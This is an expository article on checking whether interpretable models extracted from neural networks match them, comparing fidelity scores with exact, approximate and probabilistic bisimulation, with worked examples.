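# Bisimulation as a test of whether an interpretable model matches the neural network it was extracted from

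## What does it mean to extract an interpretable model from a neural network?

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks often predict well, but almost nobody can tell from several hundred thousand weights why one loan application failed and another passed. One common remedy is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the network and that people can read. The original network is called the *predictor*, and the imitation is called the *extracted model*. The extracted model can be a decision tree, a list of rules, a linear formula, a small automaton (a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) or a cut-down network.

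People study the extracted model in place of the network, so their conclusions about the network are only as reliable as the match between the two. They usually check this match by counting how often the outputs agree on a sample of inputs. Bisimulation, a notion of equivalence from computer science, is a stricter test because each system must be able to match every step of the other while producing the same outputs. The argument for such a strict test starts with how extraction works and what counting agreement can miss.

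### A tree grown on a network's outputs

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, give a typical example. Their predictor is a network that runs a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations. Every five simulated minutes, it receives a list of measurements, such as the load on each line, and selects one of 219 switching actions. They ran the trained network, kept the moments when some line carried more than 85% of its limit, and recorded three actions sampled from the network at each. They used these pairs of measurements and actions to train a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that leads to an action. The tree is 18 levels deep and has 100 end points, or leaves. Its first test is which busbar a certain piece of equipment is connected to, which a grid engineer can check. The tree was not given correct actions, so it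 learned only what the network tended to do. On test states, it chose the network's top-ranked action 78.3% of the time.

The idea dates from the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN is an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. An ordinary tree-learner runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because every test splits the data further. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests so far and labeling them with the network. To extend the tree where it has most to gain, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each node by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network disagree, then picks the node with the largest product.

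In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani refined the sampling. They intended the tree for data scientists who cannot check the complex model and can instead inspect the tree for faults, such as a correlation that the model treats as a cause. The basic version now takes a few lines of code, as in a *ReasonX* (2026) example that fits a three-level tree to the labels a small network predicts.

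### The objective

Most of these methods are ways of solving one problem, which Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write in a single line. With f for the predictor and g for the extracted model:

minimise L(g, f) + α·R(g), over all g in G

G is the family of models that count as readable, such as decision trees in which each test uses one input feature. L measures disagreement between g and f. For a classifier, the simplest choice is the share of inputs on which the two labels differ; for a numerical output, it is the mean squared difference. R measures complexity, for instance the number of leaves, and α sets how much weight complexity gets. If L is a share of inputs, R counts leaves and α is 0.001, then an extra leaf is worth adding only when it removes disagreement on more than one input in a thousand. Many methods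 cap complexity instead of weighting it. Dmitruka and Freivalds allowed 100 leaves, and Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 internal nodes.

The formula does not include the true answers to the task. In practice, L is a sum over a finite set of inputs that somebody has to choose. Vidal and Ferry contrast this with a much harder requirement, that g(x) = f(x) for every x in a stated domain. An algorithm can compile a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, into one tree with identical outputs. It helps that the forest already consists of trees.

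### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the extracted model's outputs agree with the predictor's on a given set of inputs. Accuracy is how often outputs agree with the truth. A faithful copy must therefore repeat the predictor's mistakes, even though correcting them would make it more accurate. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which studies how outsiders copy commercial models, defines fidelity as the probability that g(x) and f(x) count as similar when x comes from a chosen distribution. A fidelity figure means little unless the distribution and the meaning of "similar" are specified, because both are choices.

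The test results for TREPAN show the two quantities side by side.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task the tree agrees with the truth more often than it agrees with the network it came from.

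Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined how far the two can come apart. Eshbaugh trained small networks to predict a number, found the linear formula g that best fits each network's predictions, and scored the fit with

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

This *linearity score* is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the linear formula reproduces. A score of 1 means the formula matches the network's outputs exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always giving their average. R², the same share computed against the true values, measures accuracy. The baseline in each experiment is a linear model trained directly on the true values.

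The first dataset is artificial: y = x·sin(x) plus some noise, for x between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so no sloping line fits it. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while both linear models scored about −0.01. λ was also about −0.01, as it should be. The second dataset holds medical insurance costs. The network reached an R² of 0.87, and the baseline, a linear model built without the network, reached 0.78. The linear copy of the network reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions (λ = 0.92), but its R² on actual costs was 0.67, so it predicted costs less accurately than the baseline.

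The copy's errors can add to the network's. The copy misses 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the network misses 13% of the variation in costs. If outputs and costs have about the same spread and the two errors are unrelated, the copy should miss about 21% of the variation in costs and score 0.79. If both errors go in the same direction on every input, it scores 0.59. The actual figure lies in between. Part of the result was also inevitable, because the baseline is the best linear formula for the data it was trained on. A linear formula with a different target can at most match it on that data. The experiment adds a measurement of the gap for one small network and one family of extracted models.

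For the third dataset, California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested it on both the middle and the tails. In the high-income tail, λ was about 0.65, the same as in the middle. But the linear copy, which was clearly less accurate than the network in the middle, was more accurate in this tail because the network's error had nearly doubled. In the low-income tail, λ dropped to 0.29. So a fidelity score measured on one range of inputs may not hold on another, and it can stay the same even when the network's predictions get much worse.

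Whether any of this counts against an extracted model depends on what the model is for. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, takes up Zhou's 2004 argument that wherever the predictor errs, the extracted model can match either the predictor or the truth, but not both. Someone who wants to replace the predictor should aim for accuracy and discard the predictor afterwards. If the goal is instead to understand the predictor, the extracted model should aim for fidelity, and outperforming the predictor is a problem because it hides the predictor's weaknesses.

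The power-grid tree, for example, kept the simulated grid going for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, against 37 for the network. The tree looks attractive as a replacement, but an engineer who reads it will learn little about why the network's run ended early in at least 22 trials where the tree's did not.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

When fidelity is the goal, a score of 99% on a test set is only an average, and the disagreements may all be in the cases that matter. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined circuits, which are small parts of a language model that researchers keep running while they overwrite the rest with stand-in values. In one task, the prompt contains two names and repeats one of them, and the model should continue with the other. Circuits from GPT-2 small gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the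 prompts the full model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

The network makes few errors on this task, with only 225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts. At that rate, a circuit that matches 99.5% of the network's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong ones still scores nearly 99% overall. On a task about completing code documentation, by contrast, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers, though only about two thirds of each.

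A random sample can miss some inputs entirely. Jagielski and colleagues describe a network with 3k hidden units whose output is zero except on a fraction p^(−k) of the input space, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit inputs and nine hidden units, the output is nonzero on about one input in 16.8 million. A million random tests would miss that region with probability 94%, and an extracted model that always outputs zero would then score 100%. This is a worst-case construction and is not evidence that ordinary training produces such networks, but a random test set cannot rule them out.

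Two approximations can also agree with the original network equally often but differ in quality, depending on which outputs they miss. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, replaced the last stage of a text generator with a simple linear map that matched 97.17% of the original's word choices, with the misses concentrated in numbers and rare words. They then restored half of the missed choices in each text, varying which half. Compared with restoring choices at random, restoring rare words first improved the text's score under a separate language model, while starting with the choices where the original decoder had the narrowest margin worsened it. The effects were small, but the three methods ranked the same way in a second generator.

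The count of agreements is least informative when outputs feed into later steps. If an extracted model agrees with the predictor on 99% of steps, and disagreements are independent, the chance of a 100-step run without any disagreement is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models that carry out long tasks, and finds that error-free runs become the minority at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, this happens at 693 steps. Small gains in per-step agreement therefore allow much longer runs, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises.

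Disagreements may not be independent, though. If each run lasts a hundred steps, an average of one disagreement per hundred steps could mean one in every run, which leaves no run without a disagreement, or a disagreement at every step of one run in a hundred, which leaves 99% of runs without any. For agents in an environment, Bewley gives a reason to expect disagreements to cluster. A different action leads to a different next state, and the two models gradually move into separate regions of the state space. Fidelity measured on the states the predictor visits can then differ from fidelity measured on the states the extracted model visits. In one set of driving experiments Bewley reports, the largest trees agreed with the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

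The steps can also be layers of a network rather than moves in time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced one part of the computation in 17 layers of an 18-layer language model with more readable components, and found that the errors can compound from layer to layer. The largest replacement had the same most likely next word or word fragment as the original model on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases.

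### Systems with states

Comparing whole runs requires a description of what carries over from one step to the next. A *transition system* describes this with a set of states, the moves between them under each input, and what an observer can see in each state. For example, a machine might read 0s and 1s and display whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It has two states. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The observation is the word on the display.

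Suppose an extracted model of this machine makes the wrong move 1% of the time, at random. It agrees with the original on 99% of displays when tested one step at a time, always from the correct state. But when it runs by itself, it stays wrong after a bad move until a second bad move cancels the first, and at step 100 its display is right only 57% of the time. A model that shows a wrong word 1% of the time but recovers at once would get the same single-step score.

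The same description covers much larger systems. For a network that reads a sequence, the state is the list of numbers it holds in memory between symbols. For a controller, the state includes the environment. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained one decision tree for each drone in a simulated group, using 100,000 state–action pairs from the drone network. The trees reached 97.9% fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal turned them into a transition system with probabilities on its moves. Its state includes each drone's position on a 20 × 20 grid, its velocity and its latest message. From this model they computed a collision probability of 0.3% per run.

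If disagreements were independent, 97.9% fidelity would mean that about 12% of 100-step runs had none. Yet in simulations of the original networks, the tested safety probabilities were within 0.6 percentage points of the computed ones. That margin is wide compared with a figure of 0.3%, but for seven drones the two collision estimates were close, at 0.41% and 0.38%. Apparently most of the disagreements had little effect on collisions. They might matter a lot for another question, such as which drone reaches a target first.

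A criterion stricter than an agreement rate has to specify which behaviour it compares: the top label, the full list of probabilities, the action at each step, or the course of a whole run. It also needs an *input domain*, the set of inputs over which the claim holds. This can be every possible input, a bounded region, or a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues obtain an exact match on a single prompt by adding the leftover errors back in, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a match includes computation that the readable components do not explain. Finally, the criterion must specify how large a difference it allows and whether that limit applies on average or to the worst input in the domain, since an average difference of 1% can include much larger differences on some inputs.

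## When are two systems bisimilar?

Under the exact definition, two systems are bisimilar when each can match every move of the other and their observable outputs are identical at every step. The definition comes from research on whether two computer programs do the same job. It does not require either system to be small or readable.

### From Milner's memo to Park's definition

In 1970, the computer scientist Robin Milner wrote a memo about programmers who store data in an efficient but unnatural form while thinking of it in a natural one. For example, a program might hold text as an array of single characters while its programmer thinks in whole strings. Milner proposed comparing the real program with an ideal, unwritten version that uses the natural form. As *where simulation came from* (2025) recounts, if the real program simulates the ideal one in Milner's sense and the ideal one is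 correct, the real one is correct too. Conclusions about an extracted model are meant to carry over to the predictor in the same way.

Simulation works in one direction only. In 1980 Milner defined a two-way equivalence, which required two systems to agree for any number of steps. A year later David Park turned this into a condition that can be checked one pair of states at a time, and Pous and Sangiorgi (2019), in *Bisimulation and Coinduction Enhancements*, credit the modern formulation to him. According to *Bisimulation as a Logical Relation* (2020), Park wrote it for automata, and Milner extended it to processes, meaning programs that keep interacting with their surroundings. Logicians and set theorists found the same notion at about the same time (Sangiorgi, *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*, 2011).

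### The definition

Write s –a→ s′ for a move from state s to state s′ under input a. A relation R is a set of pairs (s, t), with s from one system and t from the other. R is a bisimulation if every pair (s, t) in it meets three conditions:

1. s and t have the same observation.
2. For every move s –a→ s′, there is a move t –a→ t′ such that (s′, t′) is also in R.
3. For every move t –a→ t′, there is a move s –a→ s′ such that (s′, t′) is also in R.

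Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation contains the pair, and two systems are bisimilar if their starting states are.

Katoen and Noll (2019) give only the second and third conditions in *Properties of Strong Bisimulation*, because they treat the labels on the moves as everything an observer can see. A machine with a display needs the first condition too. The odd/even machine, for instance, accepts both 0 and 1 in either state, so without the first condition its two states would count as bisimilar.

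Because the second and third conditions refer to R itself, applying them means proposing a list of pairs and then checking it. *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2012) gives a small example. One system alternates between inputs a and b using two states, P1 –a→ P2 –b→ P1, and another does the same using three, Q1 –a→ Q2 –b→ Q3 –a→ Q2. The obvious first list is (P1, Q1) and (P2, Q2). The first pair passes, but the second fails because the b-moves lead to P1 and Q3, and that pair is not on the list. Once (P1, Q3) is added, all three pairs pass. We check only the next moves from each pair, but the result covers runs of any length.

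The definition can also be read as a game between an attacker, who tries to show that two states differ, and a defender, who tries to show that they do not. In each round, the attacker makes a move from either of the two current states. The defender must answer from the other state with a move under the same input, and the next round starts from the two new states. A player who cannot move loses, and the defender wins any game that goes on forever. If the states have displays, the attacker also wins as soon as the displays differ. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender has a strategy that wins however the attacker plays. Otherwise, the attacker has a winning strategy, which shows where the two behaviours differ.

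### Equal traces and one-way simulation

A simpler test would compare *traces*, the sequences of actions each system can perform. Sangiorgi uses two drinks machines to show what this test misses. The first takes a coin and then lets the customer press either the tea button or the coffee button. The second takes a coin and then enters one of two states, one where only the tea button works and one where only the coffee button works. The customer cannot influence which state it enters.

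Both machines have the same traces: coin, tea button, tea; or coin, coffee button, coffee; and so on for any number of drinks. But a customer who wants tea can always get it from the first machine, while on the second the tea button sometimes doesn't work. The attacker wins the game in two rounds. It starts by putting a coin in the first machine, and the defender must match this with one of the second machine's two coin moves. If the defender moves to the tea-only state, the attacker presses the coffee button on the first machine, and the defender has no matching move. Equal traces are therefore necessary for bisimilarity but not sufficient. An extracted model could reproduce every sequence the predictor can produce and still be wrong about which options are available partway through.

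A *simulation* is a relation that meets the first two conditions but not necessarily the third. If it contains (s, t), then t can match whatever s does, though t may also have moves that s lacks. The first drinks machine simulates the second, but not vice versa, because its state after the coin offers both buttons and so can match either of the second machine's states.

Simulation in one direction is already useful for checking safety. If an extracted model simulates the predictor, every run of the predictor is also a run of the model. So if no run of the model reaches a forbidden state, no run of the predictor does either. The model may have runs that the predictor never produces, and a warning based on one of those would be false.

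Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Katoen and Noll give a counterexample, which also works with drinks machines. Machine A takes a coin and then serves tea. Machine B takes a coin and then either serves tea or jams. B can match everything A does by never jamming. A can also match everything B does, because if B jams, A moves to its tea-ready state and has nothing left to match, since a jammed machine makes no further moves. But in the bisimulation game, the attacker can put a coin in B and jam it, forcing the defender to move A to its tea-ready state. The attacker then switches sides and takes tea from A, which B cannot match. A bisimulation needs a single relation that works in both directions, and these two simulations use different relations. One pairs A's tea-ready state only with B's tea-ready state, while the other also pairs it with B's jammed state.

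### When equal outputs are enough

The drinks machines differ because a single coin can lead to two different states. A system is *deterministic* if each state has at most one move under each input. Two deterministic systems are bisimilar exactly when they have the same traces.

In a deterministic system, two states with the same traces are bisimilar, because the relation "has the same traces as" is itself a bisimulation. Here a trace is a sequence of inputs together with the observations along the way. Suppose s and t have the same traces. Then they have the same current observation. If s can move under a to s′, some trace of s starts with a, so some trace of t does too, and t can also move under a. Each state has at most one move under a given input, so t can move only to a single state t′. The traces of s′ are the traces of s that start with a, with that first step removed, and the traces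 of t′ come from those of t in the same way. So s′ and t′ also have the same traces, as a bisimulation requires.

Most trained neural networks always give the same output for the same input. If the extracted model is also deterministic, bisimulation is no stricter than agreement on every possible input sequence, though it is much stricter than agreement on a sample. To test for it, one checks a list of pairs of states instead of an endless set of sequences.

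For example, a machine that counts 1s modulo 4 has states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reading a 1 moves it to the next state, with 3 going back to 0, and reading a 0 leaves it where it is. Its display shows only whether the count is odd or even. We can compare it with the two-state parity machine by pairing 0 and 2 with "even" and 1 and 3 with "odd". There are four pairs with two inputs each, so eight checks establish that the machines agree on every sequence of 0s and 1s. Checking one direction is enough here because both machines have exactly one move under each input, so whenever the parity machine matches the counter's move, the counter also matches the parity machine's.

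Choice comes back in when a predictor picks its outputs at random, or when an extracted model merges states that do not behave alike.

### The same formulas

Matthew Hennessy and Milner described bisimilarity in terms of the properties a system has. Their small logic has three ways to build a formula: "some move under a leads to a state where φ holds", "φ and ψ", and "not φ". For machines with displays, the logic also needs a basic formula for each observation. The formula "some coin move leads to a state where the tea button does not work" is true of the second drinks machine and false of the first.

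Their theorem covers systems with finite branching, in which each state has only finitely many moves under each input. There, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. The proof in the thesis chapter *Preliminaries* shows why the theorem assumes finite branching. Suppose s can move under a to s′, and none of the states that t can reach under a satisfies the same formulas as s′. Then for each of those states, some formula is true at s′ and false there. Joining these formulas with "and" and putting "some move under a leads to a state where" in front gives a formula that is true of s and false of t. If t had infinitely many moves under a, the joined formula could be infinitely long.

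If an extracted model is bisimilar to the predictor, any conclusion about the model that this logic can express, such as "after input a, input b cannot lead to an alarm", therefore also holds for the predictor. If the two are not bisimilar, some finite formula is true of one and false of the other, which gives the reader a specific error to examine.

### Merging states by partition refinement

A bisimulation can also relate states of the same system. Merging the states it relates gives a smaller system, called the *quotient*. Its states are classes of bisimilar states, and class *C* moves to class *D* under *a* if some state in *C* moves to some state in *D* under *a*. Every original state is bisimilar to its class, so merging doesn't change the system's observable behavior.

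Finding the quotient by trying every relation would be slow. Katoen and Noll count 2^(k²) relations on k states, which is 65,536 for the four states of the counter. *Partition refinement* is much faster. It starts by grouping all states with the same observation as if they were equivalent, then splits any group whose members behave differently.

For the modulo-4 counter with the odd/even display, it goes as follows:

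1. Group the states by display: {0, 2} shows "even" and {1, 3} shows "odd".
2. Check input 0. Every state stays where it is, so no group splits.
3. Check input 1. States 0 and 2 move to 1 and 3, which are in the same group. States 1 and 3 move to 2 and 0, which are also in the same group. Again no group splits, and the process stops.

The two remaining groups are the states of the parity machine, so four states have become two.

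If the display instead shows only whether the count is a multiple of four, the first grouping is {0} and {1, 2, 3}. Under input 1, state 3 moves to 0 while 1 and 2 stay in their group, so 3 splits off. In the next round, 2 moves to 3 while 1 moves to 2, so they separate too. No states can be merged, even though the moves are the same as before, so whether a system has a smaller exact equivalent depends on what the observer can see.

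Someone who wanted a two-state model anyway could stop at {0} and {1, 2, 3}. Reading a 1 in the larger group can then lead either back into the group or to {0}. This model simulates the counter, so it supports some correct conclusions, such as that a single 1 never leads from one multiple of four to another, but it omits the fact that the cycle takes exactly four 1s.

Each round of refinement checks one step further ahead, so after n rounds the states still grouped together are those that agree for n more steps, as in Milner's 1980 definition. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) also describes approaching bisimilarity from above, by starting with too many pairs and removing those that fail. With finitely many states the process must end, because every round except the last splits a group. The fastest algorithms take time roughly proportional to the number of moves times the logarithm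 of the number of states. Comparing traces is much harder in general. It is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect it to need exponential time in the worst case.

A bisimilar system can have far fewer states than the original. Katoen and Noll consider n separate locks, each of which is either free or taken. Ten locks have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. If an observer sees only that somebody has taken or released a lock, and not which one, the system is bisimilar to a counter with 11 states that records how many are taken. The counter is easy to understand and leaves out nothing that this observer could detect. It can be both exact and readable because the locks are interchangeable, but a trained network may have no such symmetry.

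### Probabilities and rewards

When moves happen by chance, asking whether a matching move exists is too weak, because a move with probability 0.01 could match one with probability 0.99. In 1991 Kim Larsen and Arne Skou replaced the matching of single moves with the matching of probabilities. They required R to be an equivalence relation, which means that it sorts all the states into classes. With P(u | s, a) for the probability of moving from s to u under action a, related states s and t must satisfy

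Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | t, a), summing over all u in C,

for every action a and every class C. Only the total for each class has to match. Suppose s moves to u with probability 0.5, to v with 0.2 and to w with 0.3, while t moves to the same three states with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If u and v are in one class and w is in another, both s and t enter the first class with probability 0.7, and the condition holds. If t entered it with probability 0.699 instead, s and t would not be bisimilar at all, and the definition would treat them just like two states with nothing in common. Probabilities that people estimate from data, or that a network computes to many decimal places, hardly ever agree exactly, which is a large part of the reason for versions with a tolerance.

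Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, adds rewards. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Bisimilar states must then have equal rewards as well as equal probabilities of entering each class. If the reward depends on the action, the two states must give the same reward for each action.

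Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, write these requirements as two equations for a map φ that sends each detailed state x to a simpler state φ(x):

o(φ(x)) = o(x)

P(y | φ(x), a) = Σ P(x′ | x, a), summing over all x′ with φ(x′) = y

The first condition requires the two systems to produce the same observations, which can include rewards. The second requires the simple system to enter each of its states y with the same probability as the detailed system enters the group of states that y represents. They call this a deliberately strong requirement, and many methods use a weaker one, such as preserving only each state's value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there. A state that leads to a reward of 10 now and nothing afterwards has the same undiscounted value as one that leads to 5 now and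 5 at the next step, but the two are not bisimilar because an observer who sees the rewards can tell them apart after one step.

### What counts as a state in a neural network

None of these definitions specifies what the states of a neural network are. Whoever makes the comparison has to choose them, and that choice determines how strong a claim of bisimilarity is.

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers and stops. The simplest way to describe it with states and moves is to treat the whole computation as a single step. The system has one starting state, and each input x leads to a final state that displays the output f(x). If an extracted model g is described the same way, the two starting states are bisimilar exactly when g(x) = f(x) for every x in the input domain. Vidal and Ferry distinguish this strict requirement from agreement on a sample. Calling a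 decision tree bisimilar to a classifier in this sense means only that they are the same function, so the vocabulary of states and moves adds nothing.

If each layer is treated as a step, a state is a position in the network together with the list of numbers at that position, and a move is the calculation of the next layer. If only the final output is visible, two networks with equally many layers are still bisimilar under the same condition as before. But the definition now also applies within one network, where two lists at the same layer are bisimilar if the remaining layers turn them into the same output. For instance, if the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, then (3, 5) and (4, 4) are interchangeable. Research on compressing networks instead treats individual neurons as the things to merge.

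Intermediate steps matter more when somebody can see or change what happens between them. Sangiorgi compares a program that sets X to 2 with one that sets X to 1 and then adds 1. Run alone, both finish with X = 2. But if another program sets X to 2 between the second program's two steps, the second program finishes with X = 3. Similarly, two networks with identical outputs may respond differently when a researcher overwrites the values in a hidden layer, which is done to isolate circuits in language models. If overwriting counts as an input, networks that were bisimilar without it may no longer be bisimilar.

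For a network that reads a sequence, the natural steps are steps in time. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers h in memory and computes a new list F(h, x) when it reads the symbol x. Suppose φ assigns a state of a finite automaton to each list h. This gives a bisimulation if, for every h that the network can reach and every symbol x, the automaton's output in state φ(h) equals the network's output at h, and reading x takes the automaton from φ(h) to φ(F(h, x)). These are the equations for decision processes without the chance element. A memory of 100 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^3200 possible settings, too many for partition refinement to list one by one, so a proof has to deal with whole regions of settings at once. A language model that can look back over all the text so far has no memory of fixed size, and the simplest choice of state is the text itself.

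Even if a controller has no memory, its state includes the environment, which its actions change. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri combine an environment with a fixed policy, a rule for choosing an action from each observation. The combined system runs without outside input because the policy supplies every action.

Two controllers that give the same action for every observation produce bisimilar systems when each runs in the same environment, but controllers that differ can also produce bisimilar systems. For example, a robot with its front against a wall stays put whether its controller chooses "forward" or "wait". If two controllers differ only in this situation, and the observer sees only the robot's position, the two systems are bisimilar. They would not be bisimilar if the wall were removed or the observer could see the chosen action. A claim that an extracted controller is bisimilar to the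 original therefore holds for a particular environment and a particular set of observations. Harmless differences like this may partly explain why Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees had nearly the same collision rate as the networks, but equal collision rates would not make the two systems bisimilar.

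## How can the degree of equivalence be tuned?

Exact bisimilarity is all or nothing, and most extracted models would fail the test, so researchers have loosened the definition. They allow a gap between the model's observations and the network's, give later steps less weight, restrict the inputs or the length of a run, accept a small chance that the whole claim is wrong, or limit what the observer can do. Each change makes smaller models possible but weakens the claim in a different way.

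### A tolerance on observations

The most direct change comes from control engineering, where observations are often measurements such as a temperature or a position. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) requires observations to be close rather than equal. A relation R is an *ε-approximate bisimulation* if the observations of every pair of states in R differ by at most ε and, as in the exact definition, any move from either state can be matched by a move from the other so that the resulting states are also paired in R. Setting ε to 0 restores the exact definition. Because each new pair must meet the same limit, the gap between matched observations stays within ε at every later step. An average error of ε, or an error of ε measured one step at a time, would not guarantee this.

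The smallest ε that works measures the distance between the two systems. If both are deterministic, it is the largest gap that any shared sequence of inputs can produce between them. It can also be used as a safety margin. If an extracted model of a drone never comes within 2 metres of a wall, and its position stays within 0.5 metres of the drone's position under the original network, then the drone under the original network never comes within 1.5 metres of the wall. The tolerances of successive approximations can add up, so closeness within a fixed ε is not transitive, unlike exact bisimilarity. Research on network compression also sets a tolerance, written δ, on weights and biases.

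A tolerance is only useful if observations can differ slightly. Two class labels either match or do not, so for a classifier the tolerance has to apply to the scores. If every score of the extracted model is within ε of the predictor's, the two assign the same label whenever the predictor's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than 2ε. Otherwise, the labels may differ.

### When errors die out

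Whether any fixed tolerance can hold over a long run depends on what the system does with small errors. Take a system whose state is one number x, which changes with each input u according to

x′ = λx + u

The copy makes the same calculation and then rounds the result to the nearest 0.1. Both start from the same value and receive the same inputs. Each step multiplies the existing gap e by λ, and rounding adds at most 0.05, so

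e′ ≤ λe + 0.05

We pair every x with every rounded value within ε of it. These pairs form an approximate bisimulation if a gap of ε cannot grow, which means λε + 0.05 ≤ ε. For λ below 1, the smallest such ε is 0.05/(1 − λ).

| λ | Largest gap after 10 steps | After 50 steps | Over any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | no limit |
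| 1.1 | 0.80 | 58 | no limit |

Rounding errors usually partly cancel, so the gap is typically smaller than these figures, but some input sequences bring it arbitrarily close to them. The copy is equally accurate at a single step in all four rows, but when λ is below 1 the system is *contracting*, meaning that it brings nearby states closer together, so old errors fade as new ones arrive.

A tighter tolerance requires more states. If λ is 0.9 and every input lies between −1 and 1, a run that starts between −10 and 10 stays in that range, and the copy needs 201 states for a tolerance of 0.5. For a tolerance of 0.1, the copy must round to the nearest 0.02, which takes 1,001 states.

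*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) proves a general version for systems that switch between several modes. The main condition is that any two runs under the same switching converge, wherever they start. A fine enough grid of states then achieves any tolerance above zero. The proof uses the same inequality as the rounding example, with a suitable measure of distance in place of e.

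The more slowly runs converge, the finer the grid must be. Researchers modeled a voltage converter in which the gap between two runs shrinks by only about 0.7% per step, so the distance to the nearest grid point has to be at most 1/145 of the tolerance. A grid with a spacing of 0.025 gave a tolerance of 2.6, far larger than the 0.4 by 0.1 region in which they wanted to keep the converter. The guarantee was correct, but they described the model as of no practical use. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller would take 100 times as many grid points in each of two directions, or 10,000 times as many states.

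The growth is worse when the state has more than two numbers. Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, modelled heating in buildings with random disturbances. They could not build a single finite model of the whole system for more than ten rooms. They reached fourteen by modelling rooms separately and combining the results, which again relied on a stability condition. A recurrent network with 100 numbers in its memory has no such obvious division into parts.

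Contraction also conflicts with some of the things networks do, such as remembering the first symbol of a text, which requires runs that differ only in that symbol to stay apart. But contraction is sufficient, not necessary. With λ = 1, and with a starting value and inputs that are all multiples of 0.1, rounding changes nothing and the copy is exact. Similarly, every 1 that the odd/even machine reads affects all its later states, yet a two-state model can follow it forever. An extracted automaton can also do this if the network keeps its memory in well-separated clusters and pulls small errors back towards the centre of each.

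### Tolerances on timing and probability

A program on a chip reacts at the next tick of a clock, so it can produce the right value slightly late. An approximate equivalence can therefore allow small differences in timing as well as in value. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024) uses a definition with two tolerances, ε for values and h for the times of matching events. This looser definition lets a mathematical model count as equivalent to the code that implements it, but the match no longer guarantees the exact order of two nearly simultaneous events.

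For systems with random transitions, *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) describes a version that applies the tolerance to probabilities. If s enters some set of states with probability p, then t must enter the related states with probability at least p − ε, and vice versa. For example, a tolerance of 0.001 is enough to relate two states that enter a class with probabilities 0.7 and 0.699.

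Such a tolerance applies to each step separately, so mismatches build up over a long run, just as one-step disagreements do. With a tolerance of 0.001, the chance of at least one mismatch in 1,000 steps can reach about 63%.

### A distance for decision processes

Two states in a Markov decision process can differ in their rewards, their transition probabilities, or both. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) combines these differences into a single number that changes only slightly when an estimated probability changes by a tiny amount.

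Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extended the theory to states of two separate processes, which is the case that matters for an extracted model. For s in the first process and t in the second, the *bisimulation metric* is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + γ·W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | t, a)) }

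R is the reward and P gives the probabilities of the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts compared with the current one.

W is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two sets of probabilities. If each probability is a pile of sand on a possible next state, W is the least work needed to rearrange the first set of piles into the second. The work of moving sand from u to v is the amount moved times the distance between u and v. A small shift of probability between similar states therefore gives a small W, while the same shift between very different states gives a larger one.

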